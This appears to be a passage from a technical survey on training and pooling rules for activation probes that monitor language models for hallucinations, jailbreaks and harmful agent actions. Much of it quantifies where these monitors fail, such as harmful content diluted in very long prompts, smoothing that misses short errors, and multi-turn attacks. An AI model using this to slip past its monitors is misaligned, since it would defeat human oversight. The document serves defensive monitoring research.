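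This situation is known in machine learning as multiple-instance learning, where training items come in bags and only the bags have labels. A positive bag contains at least one positive item, and a negative bag contains none. If we treat each answer as a bag and its tokens as the items, every token in an accepted answer can reliably be labeled 0. For a rejected answer, we know only that at least one token should be labeled 1.

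Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply this idea to invented facts. Their method, HaMI, uses a small network to give each token a score from its activations. It then averages the $k$ highest scores in each answer, where $k$ is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. Writing $\bar f^{+}$ for this average in a wrong answer and $\bar f^{-}$ for the average in a correct one, the main loss is

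$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MIL}} = 1 - \bar f^{+} + \bar f^{-}.$$

If scores run from 0 to 1, the loss is 0 when the top tokens of wrong answers score 1 and the top tokens of correct answers, which are the hard negatives, score 0. A second term penalises the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores, because neighbours usually belong to the same statement.

Niu and colleagues tested the selection rule against always reading the first or the last token. The table gives AUROC on two question sets, TriviaQA and SQuAD.

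| Tokens used | TriviaQA, Llama 8B | SQuAD, Llama 8B | TriviaQA, Mistral 12B | SQuAD, Mistral 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.849 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.799 |
| Last | 0.890 | 0.804 | 0.873 | 0.825 |
| Highest-scoring $k$ | 0.897 | 0.826 | 0.903 | 0.837 |

Choosing tokens by score beats using the last token every time, but only by 1.8 points on average. Each test set has about 400 questions, so each AUROC has a standard error of around 0.02. The last token does well because the model has processed the whole answer by then, and its activations can reflect an earlier mistake.

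The answers in these four tests average 10 to 17.5 tokens, so $k$ is typically 2. For the digoxin answer, the same rule gives $k=201$. A perfect monitor that scored the four dose tokens 1 and all others 0 would then have a top-$k$ average of only 0.02. Training could lower the loss further only by raising the scores of 197 harmless tokens. A fixed $k$ of about 4 would suit this answer better, but a developer rarely knows in advance how many tokens an error will take up.

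Results on short answers also don't predict results on long ones well. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 AUC lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. Training on more short answers didn't close the gap.

### The highest token in a labelled span

With labels on spans, the bags are much smaller. The monitor has to find the wrong digits in "born in 2002" instead of in a whole biography. Obeso and colleagues combine a loss on every token with a span-max loss, which uses only the highest-scoring token of each span:

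$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i \in T} w_i\,\ell(y_i,p_i) \;+\; \omega\sum_{s \in S}\ell\big(y_s,\ \max_{i\in s} p_i\big).$$

$T$ is the set of all tokens and $S$ is the set of annotated spans, which cover both fabricated and real entities. A token inside a span takes the span's label, and a token outside every span is labeled 0. The weight $w_i$ is the span weight of 10 described earlier.

Suppose the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, and the monitor gives a probability of 0.05 to "born" and "in", 0.2 to the first three digits and 0.6 to the last. The token loss pushes up the probability for "born" with a strength of 0.95, and for the last digit with a strength of only 0.4. The span-max loss pushes up only the last digit's probability, also with a strength of 0.4.

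If the date is correct, the span has a label of 0, and the span-max loss lowers the last digit's score. Once that score falls below 0.2, another digit has the highest score, and training lowers that one instead. The loss is therefore low for a fabricated span when just one token scores high, but for a correct span only when every token scores low. The monitor learns which token matters from this asymmetry. The word "born" appears with both correct and incorrect dates, so training on the correct ones lowers any score it gains from the incorrect ones.

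The span-max loss works poorly at the start of training because an untrained monitor's highest-scoring token is more or less random, and no other token in the span gets a gradient. Obeso and colleagues therefore raise $\omega$ gradually from 0 to 1. Early training uses the token loss, which gives every token a gradient even though some labels are wrong, and later training concentrates on the most informative token in each span.

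A reimplementation needs care here because the formula sums losses rather than averaging them, and there are far more tokens than spans. The legal memo from the earlier example has 13 case names of 15 tokens each and 1,805 background tokens, so its token weights sum to 3,755, compared with 13 spans. If an average token and an average span had equal losses, the span-max term would equal the token term only at $\omega = 0.997$. With a steady increase in $\omega$, the span-max term would be larger only in the last 0.3% of training. Averaging each term over its own items would make the terms equal halfway through training.

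Background text has no loss when $\omega$ reaches 1, because it belongs to no span. The monitor's scores on ordinary prose could then drift up. The main tests wouldn't reveal this on long answers, since they score only annotated entities, each by its highest-scoring token. An operator who raises an alarm on any high-scoring token would notice. Stopping $\omega$ at 0.9, or treating each background sentence as a harmless span, would probably avoid the problem.

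Obeso and colleagues trained two kinds of monitor with this loss, a linear probe and a LoRA probe. The LoRA probe also trains low-rank adapters, small extra matrices inside the watched model's layers, so that the activations become easier to classify. The table gives both probes' results on LongFact and on HealthBench, whose medical questions weren't in the training data. Recall is at a 10% false positive rate.

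| Test and monitor | AUC, Llama 8B | Recall, Llama 8B | AUC, Llama 70B | Recall, Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, linear | 0.854 | 0.59 | 0.867 | 0.65 |
| LongFact, LoRA | 0.894 | 0.68 | 0.905 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench, linear | 0.856 | 0.58 | 0.873 | 0.65 |
| HealthBench, LoRA | 0.896 | 0.68 | 0.906 | 0.71 |

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, takes much more compute but reached only 0.72 and 0.71 AUC on LongFact. The monitors do no worse on medical answers, which is encouraging for the digoxin case. They also work on mathematical solutions, with an AUC of 0.88 for both LoRA probes, although they weren't trained on labelled wrong steps.

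A drawback of the adapters is that they change the model that writes the answers. A penalty on changes to the model's predictions kept the 8B model close to its original behaviour and still gave an AUC of 0.890. Recall is the more serious limit. When Obeso and colleagues made the model abstain whenever any token scored too high, achieving a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

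These figures compare probes and not losses, so they don't show how much the span-max term contributes.

### Softmax weighting

A maximum gives all the gradient to one token. A softer version gives every token some weight, but more to tokens with higher harm scores. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, developed such a loss at Anthropic for probes that stop people from extracting weapons information from Claude. Their labels cover whole exchanges between a user and the model. Leaving out a smoothing step for the moment, the loss for an exchange with label $y$ is

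$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell\big(y,\sigma(z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the weights favour high logits. As $\tau$ approaches 0, all the weight goes to the token with the highest logit, and as $\tau$ grows, the weights approach equality. Cunningham and colleagues use $\tau=1$.

When the four dose tokens each have a logit of 3 and the other 1,996 tokens in the digoxin answer each have a logit of −2, the dose tokens contribute $4e^{3} \approx 80$ to the sum and the others contribute $1{,}996\,e^{-2} \approx 270$. The dose tokens therefore get 23% of the weight, compared with 0.2% in a plain average.

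This weighting is motivated by pairs of exchanges that share a harmless opening, only one of which later turns harmful. Cross-entropy with copied labels pushes the monitor's output to 0.5 throughout the opening, as in the digoxin example. Softmax weighting gives little weight to tokens with low logits, so the monitor can score the opening as harmless with little penalty even when the exchange later turns harmful. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a large penalty, which suits a monitor whose first alarm cuts off the rest of the response. Cunningham and colleagues considered weighting tokens by confidence in either direction, but this would penalise the monitor for confidently scoring the opening as harmless when the exchange later turns harmful.

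### Length and temperature

How well the argument works depends on how much of the text is harmful. Suppose a rejected digoxin answer and an accepted one share 1,996 tokens and differ only in a four-token dose at the end. The shared tokens have the same logit $z$ in both answers. In the accepted answer they hold almost all the weight, and training pushes them down. In the rejected one they split the weight with the dose tokens, which have a logit of $a$, and training pushes them up. If each training step treats the weights as constants, the two pushes cancel when

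$$e^{z} = 1 - \frac{4}{1{,}996}\,e^{a}.$$

With $a=3$, the shared tokens settle at a probability of 0.49, barely below the 0.5 that copied labels give. The balance point disappears only when $a$ exceeds $\ln 499 \approx 6.2$, and the shared tokens' probability can then fall towards 0. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens were harmful, as in a long set of weapons instructions, a logit just above 1 would be enough.

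A lower temperature largely fixes this. With $\tau = 0.1$, the same calculation for four dose tokens gives a required logit of about 0.3.

Another choice is whether the gradient passes through the weights. If training differentiates the whole formula, the slope for token $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_s} = w_s\left[(p_s - y) + \frac{\ell_s - \mathcal{L}}{\tau}\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy slope. The second term appears because raising a token's logit also raises its weight, which lowers the average loss if that token's loss is below average. The table compares the losses on the rejected digoxin answer, again with logits of 3 and −2.

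| Loss | Pull on one dose token, relative to one harmless token | Dose tokens' share of the upward pull |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, copied labels | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| Focal loss, $\gamma=2$, copied labels | 0.0003 | 0.00006% |
| Softmax, $\tau=1$, constant weights | 8 | 1.6% |
| Softmax, $\tau=1$, gradient through weights | 605 | 55% |
| Softmax, $\tau=0.1$, constant weights | over $10^{20}$ | almost 100% |

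Focal loss is the worst choice here. When a harmless token has a copied label of 1, the monitor's correct low score counts as a large error, so focal loss keeps pushing that score up at full strength and gives almost no weight to the dose tokens. Softmax weighting instead gives more weight to the tokens that already have high harm scores.

With constant weights and $\tau=1$, the dose tokens hold 23% of the weight but still get only 1.6% of the pull, because they are already close to their label.

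Passing the gradient through the weights helps a lot in a rejected answer. Once the dose tokens hold more than about 42% of the weight, it also lowers the logits of the harmless tokens. But in an accepted answer, it can raise logits that should stay low. If four correct digits mistakenly have a logit of 3 and the other 1,996 tokens are at −2, training correctly lowers the four digits' logits but also raises the others, because a higher weight on them dilutes the loss from the false alarm. Treating the weights as constants avoids this, and a low temperature makes up for the lost emphasis on the decisive tokens.

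The main risk of these losses is that they reinforce whatever scores the monitor already assigns, and no temperature removes this risk. If the word "digoxin" happens to score highest early in training, the loss on a rejected answer raises its score further. Accepted answers that mention digoxin correct this, so the training data need plenty of them.

### The price of smoothing

Cunningham and colleagues don't apply the loss to the raw logits. They first average the logits over a sliding window of $M=16$ tokens:

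$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}.$$

Without averaging, one token with an abnormal activation could cause the monitor to flag a whole exchange. Averaging makes the monitor respond only to a run of suspicious tokens. This suits the detection of instructions for making a weapon, which usually span many sentences.

It suits a wrong dose much less. If a single wrong token sits among neighbours at −2, the window's average is positive only when

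$$\frac{z - 15 \times 2}{16} > 0,$$

which requires a logit above 30. The probability would differ from 1 by less than one part in a trillion. Four neighbouring dose tokens each need a logit above 6, while the 20-token call that deletes the customer records fills the window on its own and needs nothing extra.

Smoothing also undoes much of the softmax weighting for short errors. When the dose tokens have logits of 3, the highest window average is only −0.75, and the 19 windows that touch the dose together get 2.8% of the weight, compared with 23% for the four dose tokens without smoothing. Each window's gradient is split equally among its 16 logits, so in a window that contains the whole dose, the 12 harmless tokens are pushed up as much as the four dose tokens, much as if the label had been copied to every token in that short stretch.

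The arithmetic is a little too pessimistic, because the tokens right after a wrong dose may also score above −2. Even so, a developer who wants to catch wrong numbers should use either a window no longer than the error or no window.

### Results for Constitutional Classifiers++

To test the loss, Cunningham and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They set each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then measured how many of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts (prompts that try to get past a model's safeguards) would have succeeded. Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced that number, and using both worked best. Performance peaked with a smoothing window of around 16 tokens and got worse with much longer ones.

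Cunningham and colleagues also tried a loss based on the highest probability so far in the exchange, and a version that shifts to that loss gradually, much as Obeso and colleagues do with $\omega$. Both did worse than smoothed softmax weighting. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the pure maximum is hard to train because only one token gets a gradient.

This isn't strong evidence against span-max. A running maximum makes a prediction at every token, and if the exchange ends badly, the label is 1 from the first token. The running maximum is still low during the harmless opening, so training raises the scores of those tokens, just as it does when the exchange's label is copied to every token. Span-max avoids this problem because it has only one loss per span.

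The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It almost matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and beat a smaller one, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with a text monitor worked better than combining two text monitors, because the probe's scores were less similar to theirs.

In the production version, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a second classifier. The combined system refused 0.05% of queries. In about 198,000 attempts, paid attackers found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

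These tests count an attack as stopped if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in the exchange, so they don't measure whether the alarm came at the right place.

### Chunk labels and the Iris Cyber Probe

Alarms in the right place were a main aim of the Iris Cyber Probe, whose labelled chunks came up earlier. Alfano and colleagues apply the softmax-weighted loss inside each chunk $c$ instead of over a whole session:

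$$\alpha_{c,t} = \frac{e^{z_t/\eta}}{\sum_{t' \in c} e^{z_{t'}/\eta}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{t\in c}\alpha_{c,t}\,\ell\big(y_c,\sigma(z_t)\big).$$

No gradient passes through the weights $\alpha_{c,t}$, and the temperature $\eta$ is 0.1. As $\eta$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the chunk-max loss, which applies cross-entropy only to the highest-scoring token in the chunk. The chunk-max loss is the span-max loss with chunks in place of entities. The final probe uses no smoothing.

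Harmful and harmless chunks get equal total weight, and so do the user's requests and the agent's actions. Since 22% of the training chunks are harmful, each harmful chunk needs only about 3.5 times the weight of a harmless one. Balancing single tokens in a sparse agent session would take a class weight in the thousands.

Alfano and colleagues tested what the labels contribute by training pairs of probes that differed only in whether the softmax ran over a chunk or over a whole session with a single label. They didn't compare softmax weighting with a maximum or with plain cross-entropy. The table shows one pair of probes, scored by the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate, rescaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

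| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful actions | Finding harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The other two pairs, which used different learning rates, showed the same pattern. A probe trained on session labels is slightly better at recognising a harmful session but not much better than chance at finding the harmful part.

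This is the clearest evidence on how well a monitor can find the decisive tokens by itself. Each session has only one label, and the loss rewards a high score anywhere in a harmful session, whether or not it falls on the deletion. The monitor can therefore rely on any token that reveals the session is harmful, such as a suspicious remark in the first message or a sentence long after the damage. The Iris probe also has a small recurrent network that carries information from token to token, so its scores can stay high after something harmful appears.

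The finished probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a large language model used as a text monitor, caught 72.7%. Both used thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in separate validation data. The table adds two other probes trained on the same chunk labels: an MLP that reads each token separately, and a probe that uses attention pooling, described below. All figures are percentages.

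| Monitor | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.1 | 10.8 | 94.1 | 5.4 |
| MLP | 83.3 | 8.7 | 92.7 | 5.3 |
| Attention pooling | 88.4 | 16.7 | 93.0 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7 | 7.2 | 92.6 | 5.9 |

Iris also flagged more harmless chunks than Kimi K3, so part of its 20-point lead comes from a more sensitive setting. Most of the lead seems real, because Iris is ahead across the whole range of false positive rates up to 10%, scoring 0.884 on the rescaled measure against Kimi K3's 0.781. On whole sessions, the two monitors perform almost equally well.

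Iris has another advantage in this test because the same judge model, using the same policy, produced both its training labels and the test labels. Kimi K3 got that policy in its prompt but had never seen the judge's decisions. Some of Iris's lead may therefore come from training on this judge's decisions. On a public set of single requests about cyberattacks, Kimi K3 and two other text monitors did slightly better than Iris at low false positive rates.

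The probe performed well on attacks from outside. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks by an automated attacker called Shade, which had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against the unmonitored model. With Iris in place, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm. But because the attacks were replayed, Shade could not adapt to the probe. Iris raised a false alarm in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions.

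Even with chunk labels, Iris locates harm imperfectly. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful sessions but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless sessions. Some of these alarms are probably correct, since the judge had missed harm in many of the chunks, but some may come from the probe's memory of earlier harm. Of the 2,828 harmful sessions, 1,586 had their first alarm in the first harmful chunk, 795 had it later, and 168 had no alarm.

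### Learned attention pooling

The losses so far use the monitor's harm score to decide which tokens count. Attention pooling learns a separate score for that. In its simplest form, a learned vector $q$ gives each token a weight, and the probe classifies the weighted average of the activations:

$$a_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{q\cdot h_{t'}}}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_t a_t h_t + b\Big).$$

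The text then has one probability and one ordinary loss, so no token needs a label. But $q$ and $w$ are difficult to train because each depends on the other. An untrained $q$ spreads its attention evenly, so the four dose tokens make up only 0.2% of the average. They hardly affect the classifier's output, so $w$ learns little about doses, and without a useful $w$, training does little to shift $q$ toward those tokens.

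A shortage of harmful texts makes this worse, because the monitor can learn which tokens matter only from those texts. Bakker and Louizos (2026) ran into this problem in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* while building probes that work on several models. They describe each token by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, instead of by its raw activations. They trained the probes on 600 prompts per dataset to recognise unsafe responses, which were the minority.

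Attention pooling consistently did much worse than a plain average over tokens. Giving the two classes equal weight did little for the plain average and made it worse when the probe was moved to another model. The same change helped attention pooling substantially, but it still trailed the plain average overall. On one of the two datasets, attention pooling came close on short responses and fell furthest behind on long ones, as we would expect from dilution.

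Attention pooling did about as well as averaging when Bakker and Louizos used ordinary activations from a single model, so the gap isn't a general failure of attention. They can't say whether the anchored representation itself, the small training set or something else causes the gap.

Some developers add terms to the loss to force attention onto a few tokens. OutGuard, a monitor for models that handle images and text, comes from Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*. Like HaMI, it treats a response as a bag of tokens with one label, but it combines them by attention. One extra term is the entropy of the attention weights,

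$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\sum_t a_t \ln a_t .$$

Attention spread evenly over 2,000 tokens has an entropy of 7.6, compared with 1.4 when it is spread over only the four dose tokens, so lowering the entropy term concentrates the weights on fewer tokens. Another term makes the most-attended tokens resemble one another and differ from the rest. The attention score also passes through a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 for each of its components.

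OutGuard reached an AUROC of 0.973 on the model LLaVA 1.6. It trains one classifier per layer and keeps only those that score above 0.9 on validation data. When Li and Zhan removed the gate or either of the two extra terms, no layer passed, so there was no monitor left to test. The classifiers may have been only slightly worse. Removing the attention mechanism altogether did less damage than removing the parts that constrain it, which suggests that attention without those constraints can be worse than no attention.

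More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The attention probe that Alfano and colleagues tested had over a million labelled chunks and balanced classes, yet it flagged 16.7% of harmless chunks, the most of the four monitors in the table above. The probe pools over everything read so far, so a token that once attracted strong attention stays in the average for the rest of the session. This matters little for judging whether a session as a whole is harmful, which the probe did nearly as well as Iris, but it is a handicap when the alarm has to stop after the agent refuses and start again at the next dangerous call.

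## Turning token scores into one alarm in long texts

A monitor that scores every token of the digoxin answer produces 2,000 scores, but the operator has to make a single decision about whether to send the answer. A pooling rule combines the token scores into one score for the whole text, and the monitor raises an alarm if that score exceeds a threshold. The choice of rule often matters little for short texts, but for long ones it can make the difference between catching 1% of attacks and catching 99%.

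Suppose a very good monitor gives each of the four dose tokens a logit of 8 and each of the other 1,996 tokens a logit of −2. The table applies six common rules to an answer of $n$ tokens with logits $z_t$.

| Rule | Score for the text | Digoxin answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t z_t$ | −1.98 |
| Last token | $z_n$ | −2 |
| Maximum | $\max_t z_t$ | 8 |
| Moving average, $\alpha=0.5$ | $\max_t e_t$, with $e_t=\alpha z_t+(1-\alpha)e_{t-1}$ | 7.4 |
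| Maximum of rolling means, $w=10$ | $\max_t \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} z_{t-k}$ | 2 |
| Attention | $\sum_t a_t z_t$, with learned weights $a_t$ that sum to 1 | between −2 and 8 |

The answer with the wrong dose averages −1.98, and the same answer with the correct dose would average −2, so the error barely changes the mean. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because it would separate the two reliably only if harmless answers all averaged within 0.02 of each other. An answer about drug doses probably averages higher than one about gardening, even when the dose is correct.

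In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the moving average for probes because the mean did badly on long prompts. Their mean probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier they tested. The moving average's performance fell between that of classifiers using roughly 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model. They average probabilities rather than logits.

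The maximum of rolling means comes from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which used windows of 40 tokens. With a window that long, the digoxin answer would score only −1. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the eight highest windows of 16 tokens, so that several windows have to support an alarm. But as the formula is written, the windows overlap, so a single extreme token lies in 16 of them and all eight of the highest windows can contain it.

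Attention also depends on text length, though less obviously. Suppose the dose tokens' attention scores exceed every other token's by 6. In a text of 2,000 tokens, they get 45% of the weight, and the text scores 2.5. In a text of 900,000 tokens, the same advantage gives them 0.2% of the weight, and the score drops to −1.98. The score reaches 0 at an advantage of 4.8 in the short text and 10.9 in the long one. Training only on short texts doesn't push a probe to learn the larger advantage.

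### Dilution in probes and text monitors

Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), in *Speculative Probing*, hid personal information in half of a set of documents of about 2,000 tokens. A small network reading the mean of the activations classified 72% of 100 test documents correctly. A MultiMax probe, a design by Kramár and colleagues, got all of them right. MultiMax gives each token several learned scores, called heads, takes the maximum of each head separately and adds the results:

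$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_t z_t^{(h)}.$$

The two probes also read different layers of the model, so the pooling rule may not explain the whole gap.

Text monitors have no explicit pooling rule, but their attention layers do a similar job and suffer from the same dilution. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, placed harmful passages in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 guard models on the result. Average recall fell from 76% at 256 words to 25% at 32,768 words. When they instead filled the same space with copies of the harmful passage, recall fell only from 85% to 67.5%, so most of the loss comes from dilution rather than length alone. Results varied widely between guards. At 32,768 words, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of harmful texts, while ShieldGemma caught none.

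Chen and colleagues recover much of the lost recall by splitting the text into chunks and checking each one. If an alarm on any chunk counts as an alarm on the whole text, this is the same as taking a maximum over chunks, so it has the same problem as taking a maximum.

Reading only the last token is also unreliable because activations at the end of a text change with its length. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) studied a guard that compares a prompt's final activations with those of 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. With short examples, the guard's average AUROC for harmful content fell from 0.742 on short prompts to 0.554 on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Using longer examples for the long prompts raised the latter to 0.722. Also reading every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it to 0.828. Correcting the length mismatch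 therefore helped more than reading additional positions.

### False alarms grow with length

A maximum gives every harmless token a chance to trigger an alarm. If each token does so with probability $10^{-5}$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ tokens is

$$1-(1-10^{-5})^n.$$

If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering the alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 1% for a harmless text of 1,000 tokens and 63% for one of 100,000. At 900,000 tokens, a false alarm is practically certain.

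Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false alarms aren't independent and tend to come in runs. Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains one false-alarm token on average. If the average run is 20 tokens long, the text's chance of a false alarm is about 5%, compared with 63% if tokens were independent. False alarms can also cluster in certain texts. If they all occur in the 1% of texts that discuss overdoses, no more than 1% of texts can trigger a false alarm, however long they are. But a toxicologist who writes such texts would get a false alarm nearly every time.

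Because token scores are correlated, taking the maximum usually produces fewer false alarms than the simple formula predicts, but the error rate on single tokens isn't enough to calculate how many fewer. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole texts of realistic length.

Raising the threshold for longer texts can keep the false-alarm rate per text constant. If tokens are independent, holding that rate at 1% means lowering the chance of a false alarm per token from $10^{-5}$ at 1,000 tokens to $10^{-7}$ at 100,000. If harmless logits follow a bell curve, the threshold rises only from 4.3 to 5.2 standard deviations above their mean, which a strong signal would still exceed. If a few odd tokens get extreme scores, the threshold has to rise further. *gridcp* (2026), a Python package for detecting sudden changes in data streams, addresses the same problem by using simulations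 to find a threshold that keeps the chance of any false alarm over a whole stream at a chosen level. A penalty that grows with time keeps that chance close to the target on streams much longer than the simulated ones.

Averaging token scores can cause more false alarms on short texts, because an average over few tokens is noisy. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) examines detectors of AI-written text that average a statistic over tokens. For one detector, a threshold meant to flag 5% of human-written texts flagged 29% of those with ten tokens.

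This matters even for long responses if the monitor scores them as the model writes. The alarm then goes off if the pooled score ever exceeds the threshold, which is equivalent to taking the maximum over time of the probe's pooled score. A running mean is noisy at the start and slow to change later. After 100,000 harmless tokens with logits of −2, a destructive 20-token call with logits of 8 raises the mean by only 0.002.

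Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, accounted for the repeated checks by setting each threshold from the highest score of each harmless response. The table shows how four probes performed on responses by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, scored as the model wrote them.

| Rule | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Median position of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
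| Mean | 90.8% | 8.1% | 29% of the way through |
| Last token | 61.8% | 14.5% | 26% |
| Rolling means | 91.3% | 1.7% | 14% |
| Attention | 82.4% | 4.7% | 15% |

The rolling means caught as many harmful responses as the mean, with a fifth as many false alarms. On completed responses, however, the mean had the highest AUROC, 0.982, compared with 0.971 for the rolling means. A developer who compared the rules only on completed responses would have picked the worse one for live use.

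### Gemini's prompts of 900,000 tokens

Kramár and colleagues tested these rules on prompts close to Gemini's maximum length. They trained on about 3,200 prompts, nearly all short. They made the long test prompts by surrounding ordinary coding requests and requests for cyberattacks with code from GitHub repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set the thresholds on short prompts, using the weighted error described earlier.

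Their preferred probe combines two of the rules above. It applies attention inside a sliding window of ten tokens and then takes the maximum over windows:

$$\max_t \frac{\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{s_{t-k}}\,z_{t-k}}{\sum_{k=0}^{9} e^{s_{t-k}}},$$

where $s_t$ is a token's attention score. A harmful token then competes for weight with nine neighbours, however long the prompt is. All figures in the table are percentages.

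| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| MultiMax | 15.31 | 0.4 | 7.76 |
| Rolling-means attention | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The mean and attention probes recognise most short attacks, so they have learned what an attack looks like. The surrounding code drowns it out.

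MultiMax missed fewer long attacks than rolling-means attention but raised more false alarms, and the difference in false alarms is much better established. On the 812 harmless long prompts, MultiMax raised 63 false alarms and rolling-means attention raised 10. Apart from the probe trained on long prompts, the published miss rates on long attacks are all multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test of 231 attacks. MultiMax would then have missed one and rolling-means attention seven.

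MultiMax's false alarms also give a rough check on how much correlation between token scores helps. It flagged 0.3% of short harmless prompts. If token scores were independent, the false alarm rate at 900,000 tokens would be about 24% if those prompts were 10,000 tokens long, the upper limit for the short attacks, and 93% if they averaged 1,000 tokens. The actual rate was 7.76%. Correlation probably explains part of the difference, and repository code may also score lower than the requests people type.

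MultiMax did much worse with 20 heads than with the usual 10, flagging 82% of the harmless long prompts. Rolling-means attention with 20 heads flagged only 1.0%. Each MultiMax head can take its maximum from a different file, so unrelated high scores have many chances to add up in a long prompt.

The last row of the table shows that attention can handle long prompts if training includes them. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the accelerators' memory, and loading them in pieces made training 22 times as expensive. The resulting probe had an overall weighted error of 2.38%, compared with 2.64% for rolling-means attention trained on short prompts and 3.53% for ordinary attention. Given the wide error bars, the extra expense seems hard to justify when rolling-means attention does nearly as well without it.

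A scoring rule that works well on long texts doesn't help with every kind of attack. In conversations that became malicious over several turns, rolling-means attention missed 26% of attacks and MultiMax missed 31%.

### Training with one rule and reading with another

To handle dilution, Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe as usual and took the maximum over tokens only at inference. The probe caught every long attack, but it also flagged 43.97% of the harmless long prompts.

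A likely reason is that attention training doesn't lower a harmless token's high logit when the token has almost no attention weight, because the token then hardly affects the loss. The maximum doesn't use the attention weights, so it selects that token.

Part of the penalty comes from the error weights, which affect both the threshold and the choice of trained copy. With the earlier, stricter weighting, the mismatched probe flagged 3.82% of harmless long prompts and missed 2.16% of long attacks. The matched probe, both trained and read with MultiMax, did about equally well, flagging 3.33% and missing 3.90%. But under that weighting the mismatched probe missed 24% of short attacks, compared with 17% for the matched one.

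The moving-average probe has a similar mismatch, because developers train it with the mean. That training constrains only the average, so a few harmless tokens can score high if the rest score low enough. On Gemini's long prompts, it missed 1.73% of attacks, compared with 99.13% for the mean, but it flagged 13.55% of harmless prompts.

Some mismatches between the training and reading rules do little harm. When Kramár and colleagues trained with rolling-means attention and read with MultiMax, the probe missed 1.73% of long attacks and flagged 1.85% of harmless long prompts. Its overall error was slightly lower than with matching rules but varied more between training runs. Reading with a maximum requires training that penalises isolated high scores, and training on a maximum over short windows does this.

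A mismatch between training and scoring can also damage the ranking of texts, which changing the threshold can't fix. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted probes to the last token and then took the maximum score over all tokens. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10. These comparisons didn't include probes trained on every token, so they don't show that taking the maximum is itself the problem.

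### When the signal is spread out

The gap between the mean and the maximum nearly disappears in reasoning traces, the long working-out that some models write before they answer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) trained probes on seven such models to predict from the prompt and the trace whether the final answer would be harmful. On a scale of 0 to 100, AUROC averaged 92.5 with the maximum, 91.3 with the mean and 72.0 with the last token. The gap between the maximum and the mean was 1.1 points before rounding.

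The average difference is small, but the gap was larger in some of the 28 combinations of model and training data. The maximum did better in 18 of them, by as much as 13.4 points, but in one the mean was 9.1 points ahead. Unlike the maximum in the table of rules, this one takes the highest value of each hidden feature across the tokens and then classifies the result, so the values of different features can come from different tokens.

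A plausible explanation for the near-tie is that a model planning a harmful answer leaves signs of it throughout the trace. If 500 of the digoxin answer's 2,000 tokens had a logit of 8, instead of only four tokens, the mean logit would be 0.5 rather than −1.98, and either rule would raise the alarm.

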